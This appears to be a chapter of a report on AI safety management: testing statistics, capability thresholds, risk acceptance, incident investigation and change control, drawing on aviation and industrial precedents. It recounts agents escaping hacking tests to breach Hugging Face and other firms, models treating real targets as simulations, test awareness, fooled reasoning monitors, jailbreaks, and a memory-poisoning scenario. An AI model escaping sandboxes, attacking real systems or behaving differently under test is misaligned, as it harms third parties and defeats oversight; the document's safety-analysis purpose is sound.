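Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

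*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Supporting a claim that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

In H-014, the company had 200 clean sessions by July. To justify the Medium rating from tests alone, it would have to show fewer than one Critical accident in 1,000 years. Under the company's assumptions, that means fewer than one escape in 50,000 sessions. Showing this would take 150,000 clean sessions, or fifteen years of testing, so the company needed to inspect the network and have people try to break out.

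Three million trials would be impractical for an aircraft but feasible for a chatbot, since a developer can run automated prompts in parallel. But the trials must also be independent and resemble real use, which is much harder to achieve. Three million prompts made by rewording 500 templates are closer to 500 independent trials than to three million.

This reasoning fails for adversaries because they don't choose their requests at random. If one prompt in ten million gets past a filter, a test of three million random prompts will probably not find one that does. But an attacker can adjust a prompt after each refusal until it works, then post it online, and the filter may then fail almost every time for anyone who copies it. The failure rate from the tests was correct for ordinary users but not for attackers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accordingly considers the availability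 of highly effective universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards on many subjects) and how it remedies them. For attackers, measuring the skilled effort needed to break in is more informative than counting refusals.

Test recognition also weakens the evidence. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognised 99% of three million clean trials, only 30,000 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. In practice nobody knows the percentage. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

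A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which its model Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation. So a developer can't assume that a model will take more care outside testing, because it may still conclude that it is in a test.

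### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

AI companies mostly avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds. A rough estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack would multiply three things:

*attacks per year = attempts per year × chance that the attacker gets the model's help × chance that the help makes the difference*

With invented figures of 20 attempts a year and probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, multiplying the three gives 0.004 attacks a year, or one every 250 years. A capability threshold mainly concerns the last factor.

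One advantage of this is that a company can test what its model knows before releasing it, whereas nobody has good data on the number of attempts. The company can also agree in advance on what will happen if the model passes a given level. Finally, a manager who wants to launch can change an estimate from 1% to 0.1% more easily than they can dismiss a test result, although companies do sometimes redefine their thresholds.

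A capability threshold leaves out the other factors that affect risk. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the attacker's chance of getting help from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. The risk rises fiftyfold, to one attack every five years, but the model crosses no threshold because its ability has not changed. Whoever sets a threshold also decides that the danger just below it is tolerable with weaker safeguards, without having to say how large that danger is.

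A model can cross a warning threshold without posing a high risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It is also a mistake to infer the level of risk from a belief about a model's abilities alone. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from models automating research as very low. The rating may still have been right, but METR (2026) concluded that the report's argument did not adequately support it, partly because the analysis was not rigorous enough.

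Industry has its own system of levels, which looks similar but works differently. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for electronic protection systems. Each level sets a limit on how often a protective function may fail when something calls on it:

| Level | Failures allowed when the function is needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
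| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers derive the safety integrity level from the risk they will tolerate. If a pipe in the warehouse breaks once every ten years, and the company will tolerate a poisoning once every 20,000 years, the gas detector and valve may fail at most once in 2,000 breaks, which corresponds to level 3. The level therefore specifies how reliable the protection must be, unlike a capability threshold, which specifies when a company needs protection. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels describe sets of controls and have no comparable scale of permitted failure rates, despite the similar name. SaferAI's proposal to pair each capability level with a required performance for the safeguards would make the AI and industrial systems more alike.

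Older industries also find software risks hard to rate. Because engineers can't estimate the failure probability of a software function from historical data, the American standard requires them to combine the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has. The result determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. Software that acts without giving anyone a chance to intervene gets the most scrutiny.

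This is a good precedent for rating risks without probabilities, and arguably a better one for AI agents than safety integrity levels. It also reflects the fact that the same model is more dangerous when it can act on its own, which a score based only on capability misses. Anthropic takes this into account in its threshold for misaligned models, which depends on a model's abilities, how much access it has, and how heavily people rely on it.

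### Who accepts the risk at AI companies

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or deploying the models. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. If a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

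At Anthropic, whether a decision to accept a risk goes higher depends on the kind of argument made for it, whereas in the US military it depends on the size of the risk. The same two people could accept a very low risk or a high one, provided they justified it by its benefits and did not rely heavily on arguments about competitors. One of the two is the chief executive, so the decision is already made at a senior level, but a higher rating does not by itself bring in anyone new. Requiring board approval above a stated rating would fix that with little added burden.

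Anthropic also differs in timing, because it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments, and the company must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. If an internal model has significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising them. The next Risk Report then examines whether such internal deployments look reasonable in hindsight. The company reviews models before deploying them internally, but staff may still be using a model before the public sees the case for it.

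At OpenAI, the leadership decides whether to accept a risk, while Google does not name the body that decides. None of the three frameworks has an equivalent of the military's user representative, who can withhold agreement on behalf of the people exposed to the risk. Anthropic comes closest by giving at least 200 employees the unredacted report. These employees can object, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not work for the company.

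Finding one person to speak for the whole public would be hard, but a government body could represent the public on the largest risks. For smaller risks, a developer could start with the customers who will connect an agent to their own systems.

### Judging a risk against competitors

A company that relies on marginal risk argues that its model adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Sometimes this is plainly correct, as when anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous help. The company might then prevent more harm by focusing on dangers that only its own model poses. Anthropic's collective-action argument against pausing alone also supports considering marginal risk.

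Suppose five companies sell models that would be equally useful to a terrorist, who needs only one of them. If any one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though together they provide all of the help. A company can use marginal risk to judge whether acting alone would achieve anything, but not to show that the overall situation is acceptable. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring all five to add the same filter.

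The argument also works much better for some dangers than others, and best for misuse, where one model can substitute for another. With misaligned agents, the risks mostly add up. If each of five companies runs an internal agent with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 5%. A company that makes its own agent safe removes about a fifth of that risk, so the other four agents don't excuse it from doing so. For automated research, a company has to consider how its rivals will react, because a faster model may push them to hurry, and a calculation that holds their behaviour fixed leaves out this effect.

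Anthropic's conditions for using the argument are fairly demanding. If the company judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on this comparison, it must describe how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how this affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must approve, which is sensible because commercial pressure makes the argument easy to abuse. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major role", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see the report first.

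### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, reports that the risk ratings for two of the four threat models had risen, though neither was above "low".

| Threat model | Finding in August |
|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Raised from very low to low |
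| Automated research | Still low, but with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Raised, but no higher than low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not raised |

The rating for known weapons went up because Anthropic had discovered that, for eleven months, its biological filters had not covered conversations with its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports 133 million such conversations. The earlier rating had relied on these filters being fully in place, which shows that the reliability of a residual risk estimate depends on the last check of the controls behind it.

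The report expressed less confidence about automated research partly because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, which can no longer measure further gains in their abilities. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. However, the company was not slowing development broadly.

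Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. The low rating for misalignment risk depends heavily on this claim, because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in this way. Part of the evidence for the claim comes from behavioural tests, which a model that recognises tests could pass without being safe. Anthropic also draws on its experience with earlier models, what is known about the training, and experiments with deliberately harmful training.

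Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" to "low" after Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it was less certain of them. It kept the new rating when it later released Claude Fable 5.1.

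Raising a rating because of doubt is good practice, and a company under commercial pressure could easily have decided otherwise. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, welcomed this one in *Anthropic Risk Report* because it disclosed alarming information that Anthropic was not obliged to publish. But the word "low" now covers both the size of the risk and the company's doubts about its estimate. Such labels are also coarse. Anthropic had earlier rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and the label alone would not have shown that increase.

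Readers from the defence industry could also misunderstand "low". In the American matrix, Low applies only to accidents with Negligible consequences, and an accident that could kill even one person stays at Medium or above until the hazard is gone. Anthropic uses "low" for the chance of a catastrophe that could affect the whole world. A developer that borrows the military's rules on who may accept a risk must therefore translate its own ratings first, because otherwise a junior manager could be allowed to accept a risk of global catastrophe that the developer had rated "low".

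## Turning incidents and test results into design changes

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk after learning that its models had entered other organisations' systems. Changing the rating does not reduce the risk by itself, so the company also has to find out why the incident happened, correct its hazard analysis, and change the model or the way staff use it.

Dobbe, following Leveson, says this kind of feedback should expose flaws in the original hazard analysis and design, and reveal unsafe changes in a running system before they cause losses. The feedback comes from audits, investigations and reports by the people who do the work.

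### From a report to a closed action

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and it deletes a folder of backups. An engineer notices within the hour and restores the files from another copy. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The company would then take seven steps:

1. Report: the engineer fills in a short form the same day, giving the model version, what the agent did and what prevented a worse outcome.
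2. Triage: a duty officer rates the event by how bad it could plausibly have been, and decides whether other agents must stop similar work in the meantime.
3. Investigate: staff preserve the logs and interview the engineer. They find that the agent could delete anything on the disk, and that since an update in March it had no longer asked for confirmation.
4. Correct the hazard analysis: the hazard log has an entry for lost files, which the administrator closed because the agent always asked first. The administrator reopens it.
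5. Change the design: the agent loses its permission to delete, and can only move files to a bin that empties after 30 days.
6. Verify the change: testers replay the original task and many variants, and look for new problems, such as a bin that fills the disk.
7. Close the action: someone who did not make the change confirms that it works, and the administrator tells the engineer what came of the report.

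A failed test goes through the same process as an incident. If a tester gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus and the developer blocks only that prompt, other prompts could still work, just as an agent told not to delete one folder could still delete others.

Investigators often stop too early. Dobbe warns against "root cause seduction", the search for a single cause of a complex accident, and against blaming whoever was nearest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its driver was looking at a phone. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers, and its failure to counter the complacency that automation causes, none of which Uber could have corrected by dismissing the driver.

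### Protecting people who report

Dobbe gives three common reasons people do not use a reporting system: it is confusing, nothing seems to happen afterwards, or they fear that someone will use the report against them or a colleague. A company can deal with the first two by designing a better form and answering every report, but removing the fear is harder.

American aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

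The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has therefore collected the reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove identifying details from the reports before sharing them. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

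Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment. After a new law made reporting confidential and free of penalties, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase came from controllers reporting what they used to keep to themselves, not from more dangerous airspace. A company that starts a reporting system should therefore expect the number of reported incidents to jump, and should never reward a team for reporting few.

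Protection from blame may also shelter careless people. To address this, Dobbe draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who recommends that companies handle incidents separately from performance reviews, explain how they judge incidents, include people who understand the work in those judgements, and allow appeals. An engineer at an AI company could then admit to leaving a network connection open, while someone who disabled a monitor to meet a deadline could still face discipline.

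### OpenAI's missed warnings

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and were running without the safeguards on the models customers use. They had no permission to use the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents working on separate tasks used this server as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work.

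OpenAI had several chances to stop them, as its accounts of the incident show.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response do not know how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
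| 4–5 July | The package server fails after heavy use by agents | Staff find that it has been compromised, rebuild it and block the known routes. Hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild the message board | None until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flags odd use of credentials | OpenAI investigates, tells Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

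By then, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had already gone to the police.

The June decision was a failure of triage, though a more understandable one than it seems in hindsight. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so staff may have thought the alert showed normal behaviour. A rule fixed in advance would have helped, such as stopping the test whenever an agent acts outside its test environment, whatever the likely explanation.

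The July repair shows why a company must correct its hazard analysis before it changes the design. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Two days later, agents got out through the same server by another route. The hazard was that agents could reach a server connected to the internet, and they still could after the repair.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the agents' motives. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents went looking for the answers elsewhere. Most already had the correct answer but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the later break-ins did not improve their scores.

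OpenAI was not monitoring these tests, but it estimates that its current monitors of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. Some agents identified the activity as wrong in their reasoning and took no part. A reporting system could easily include a way for such agents to alert a person.

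OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside study the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and the decision in June, which are the most instructive parts for anyone building a safety management system. OpenAI disclosed both itself and is still reviewing how its staff responded, but the public has mainly the company's own account of these events.

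### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its hacking tests for similar escapes. It stopped the tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, three days after it began notifying the affected organisations.

The models had been working in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

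The Office of Rep. Casar objected that the earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some test runs, and found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for even longer. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

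Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regretted relying so heavily on the models' own statements.

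Investigators of AI incidents can put the model back into the same situation many times, which an accident investigator cannot do with a pilot. Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. The model that had stopped carried on attacking in most reruns, so its behavior in the original incident seemed less reassuring.

The reruns also showed that Anthropic's new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the software package incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Without the reruns, the company might have counted this second set as a working control. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the incident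 periods.

### Which remedy to choose

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E ranks remedies in five levels, and designers should use the highest one they can. The table lists these levels alongside their AI equivalents and the changes both companies described after the incidents, including those in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Order of preference | Equivalent for an AI system | Example from 2026 |
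|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the hazard by design | Leave out a dangerous ability, tool or connection | Anthropic: outside testers give hacking tests no internet access by default |
| 2. Alter the design to reduce the risk | Change the training data or objectives; restrict what a tool can do | OpenAI: training rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible |
| 3. Add protective features | Filters and automatic blocks | Anthropic: a program blocks attempts to escape and ends the task |
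| 4. Add warning devices | Monitoring that alerts a person | OpenAI: monitors of models' reasoning page staff day and night |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective clothing | Usage rules, written instructions to the model, staff procedures | OpenAI: staff pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

The standard advises against relying on the fifth level alone when an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical. Before July, Anthropic's hacking tests depended on one setting in the test environment that nobody had verified. Telling the models that they had no internet access made the tests less safe, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact.

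In the standard, "training" means teaching people to avoid a danger, and it ranks last among control measures. Training a model changes the product itself, so it belongs on the second level, but it only makes safe behaviour more likely and doesn't guarantee it. In a simulation based on one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a real improvement, but the failure rate is still too high to rely on training alone. A developer should therefore record how often a trained-in behaviour fails and keep other control measures in place.

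### Why AI companies end up low on the list

Part of the reason is that a company can change a filter or rewrite a model's instructions within days, whereas retraining can take months while the product is on sale. The dangerous ability is also often the one customers want. A model that is good at finding and repairing security flaws is also good at finding them for an attacker, so removing the hazard would mean giving up much of the product. And to test for dangerous abilities, a company has to leave them in and turn some safeguards off.

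Developers also often don't know what to redesign. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of its models' biased reasoning and found no single cause, although more training on good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. When the cause is unknown, adding a filter is easier than correcting the design.

Evidence supports working further up the list. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew a model could cheat at. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems more than the version without this extra training did. Repairing faulty training tasks therefore removes one source of the behaviour, but it is laborious. In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Human reviewers had also dismissed some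 correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

Measures lower down can still be powerful. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. But these measures work only when someone has switched them on, and nobody had for the July tests. An environment with no route to the internet does not depend on anyone switching on that protection.

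### Tracking an improvement to completion

Anthropic's red-teaming goal is a good example of an improvement that others can follow from start to finish. In February 2026, Anthropic promised that by 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The test was whether the internal findings were more substantial overall.

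According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October with an automated system. It compared the system with bounties run from April to September against its biological weapons filters. The system and the bounty participants had to get past three generations of filters on the same eight questions, 24 combinations in all. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties took weeks or months.

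The 24 combinations overlap, because each question appears three times, but such a lopsided result is unlikely to be due to chance. The result doesn't cover chemical weapons, which were part of the goal, and Anthropic designed, ran and judged the comparison itself. Someone also still has to correct the filters once weaknesses are found. Faster attacks should help with verification, because a team that changes its filters every few weeks can attack each new version before relying on it, which was impossible when an attack took months.

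Anthropic had also set a goal of checking samples of its training data against its published constitution, as it had promised. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and the company stopped running it routinely before retiring the goal in October. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned. Publishing this was good practice, but a check that finds nothing new may be redundant, or it may be missing faults. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, did not flag the contractors' conversations that they did not cover. One way to tell which is to plant known faults in the data and see whether the check finds them.

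### Sharing near misses between companies

Anthropic looked for escapes because OpenAI had announced one. Without that announcement, Anthropic might still not know about its own incidents, much as TWA's pilots never heard about United's near miss. Anthropic also used the details OpenAI published to build new tests for its models.

Most sharing of this kind happens through public announcements. OpenAI also publishes reports on single incidents. In one, cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and staff stopped it about two and a half hours later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to privately exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but outsiders cannot see how much they exchange.

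METR provides a third route. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential information for a May 2026 report, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models, training data and staff. METR also raised the subject with legislators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

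*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more formal system. It noted that public databases of AI incidents record harms but not near misses. Under the proposal, developers would report both harms and near misses to governments, independent experts and each other, but would share commercially sensitive details of training only with governments. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own. This rule gives companies a reason to join, but it withholds warnings from those that refuse, including companies too careless or secretive to report their near misses, which probably need the warnings most.

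Several things discourage companies from sharing. Disclosure can invite lawsuits and investigations, and no scheme offers AI companies the kind of protection the FAA gives pilots. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not look, and may appear more dangerous as a result. Details can help attackers or embarrass the victims, which is why Anthropic released only one of its incident transcripts at first. Companies also have to choose between speed and accuracy. Other AI executives were demanding details from OpenAI within days, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but OpenAI's full report took five weeks. Anthropic published much faster after finding its incidents, but later had to correct its explanation.

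Near misses are the easiest incidents to keep quiet, because there is no victim to notify and legal reporting duties mostly concern serious events. A neutral body could collect reports of near misses and remove the names, as NASA does for aviation. Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report.

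## Deciding when a changed model needs a new assessment

Correcting a fault changes the product, and the change can create a new hazard or make an earlier test result irrelevant. A developer cannot repeat every test after every change, so it needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new assessment. The chemical, defence and medical-device industries have each written such a rule.

### Change control in older industries

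In June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. Two months earlier, staff had taken out a cracked reactor and joined the reactors on either side of it with a temporary pipe. The only drawing of the pipe was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether it could withstand the forces on it.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has required chemical plants to manage such changes since 1992. Its rule covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances (for ammonia, 10,000 pounds or more). Before changing chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, its duration, who must authorise it and whether the operating procedures need revising. The employer must also train affected workers before the plant restarts.

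The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. If a worker at the ammonia warehouse swaps a worn valve for another that meets the same specification, nobody has to review the change. A valve with a lower pressure rating needs a review even if it fits, because the exemption doesn't depend on the size of the change. The rule also requires employers to revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five years, which gives them a chance to notice the combined effect of many small changes.

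This exemption is of limited use to an AI developer. It works for valves because engineers can fully specify what a valve has to do. Nobody can do that for a model's weights, so a retrained model is never a replacement in kind, even if its test scores are similar. A new server that runs the same weights and gives the same answers might qualify.

The American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, applies to more kinds of change. Once a system is in service, the programme must keep looking for hazards that arise from changes to its interfaces, users, hardware, software or missions, and must ensure that safety staff are told about those changes. An aircraft that starts flying a new kind of mission must therefore be checked for new hazards even if the aircraft itself has not changed. Under Task 304, which is optional, the contractor analyses every proposed engineering change for new hazards and warns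 the programme office if the change would make the system less safe. The task also covers defect reports, accidents and requests to depart from a requirement.

Medical-device makers can get changes approved in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves through retraining. A December 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

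Suppose a program finds strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer has to commit to that threshold before it has a new version it wants to sell. If the new version finds only 94%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to make the program start diagnosing tumours.

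AI developers could borrow this idea. Anthropic already suggests, in a footnote to its safety policy, that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release would not need its own. Such an analysis would resemble the medical plan if it also stated the limits of the category and the tests that each new model must pass. The comparison is imperfect because a general-purpose model lacks the single job and obvious measure of success that a stroke detector has. Also, the FDA approves the manufacturer's plan, while an AI developer would usually be approving its own.

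### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in sharp turns at high speed. It activated only when sensors detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force. It could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees.

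In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly when it was close to stalling at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The tail has less effect at low speed, so engineers let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the earlier limit. They also dropped the g-force condition, because slow flight doesn't produce much g-force. After these changes, a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off repeatedly.

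Boeing's engineers considered the safety of this change and concluded that MCAS was no more dangerous at low speed than at high speed, the case they had already analysed, and they kept the existing hazard rating. They did not fully work through what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while also setting off other cockpit alarms. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Key FAA certification engineers later told government investigators that they had not known about the change.

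A Lion Air plane crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after false readings from a single sensor on each plane caused MCAS to keep pushing the nose down. An international panel of regulators found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing's redesigned version compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots.

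An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it tests an agent that drafts emails for a user to approve, then lets the agent send them without approval. The team may conclude that the old hazard analysis still applies because the weights are the same and the drafts are as good as before, but that analysis depended on a person catching bad drafts. When a change gives software more authority or removes a check on it, the developer has to redo the hazard analysis for the whole function, including what happens when it goes wrong.

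### What can change in a released AI service

The table lists seven kinds of change that a developer can make after release. Only the first alters the model itself.

| Change | Example | Earlier evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining to improve coding | Tests of both ability and behaviour |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Telling the model to be less cautious | Tests of refusals and tone |
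| Safeguards | A cheaper filter for questions about viruses | The results of attacks on the old filter |
| Tools and permissions | Access to a browser or a bank account | The analysis of what a mistake could cause |
| Thinking time | Ten times more computing power for each answer | Tests showing that a task is beyond the model |
| Memory | Notes that carry over between chats | Tests that cover one chat at a time |
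| User group | Opening a tool for vetted scientists to everyone | Assumptions about who will misuse it |

A small amount of retraining can undo a lot of safety work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. They designed those examples to do damage, but ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the model's refusals somewhat. A developer therefore can't assume an update is safe because its purpose was innocent.

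Changes to the system prompt need no training and can take effect within minutes. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, which changed the instructions and code around the model, and said the underlying model was not the cause. Testing Grok's weights alone would have missed the problem.

With more thinking time or better tools, a model can sometimes complete a task that it otherwise always fails. OpenAI allows for this by running its capability tests with the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. A developer that tests this way can later give customers more thinking time without invalidating the result, but it needs new tests if it goes beyond the tested level.

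Changes can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one team gives an assistant a memory and another lets it send email. A hostile web page could then plant a false note in the memory, and a week later the assistant might read the note and forward the user's contracts to a stranger. Without email, the assistant could do little with the note, and without memory, it would retain nothing from the page after the chat ended. If each team reviews only its own change, both may approve correctly and still miss the combined risk, which is a good reason to have one person review all the changes planned for a release.

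Finally, the evidence can go out of date even when the developer has changed nothing. Outsiders find new jailbreaks and build better software around the model, so OpenAI treats any single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do. The developer may also learn something new about the model. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had Critical cyber capability, it began monitoring all use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training runs and tests.

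### When the frameworks call for a new analysis

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic required a new full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements from later training had accumulated. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six because frequent testing took time that teams should have spent improving the tests.

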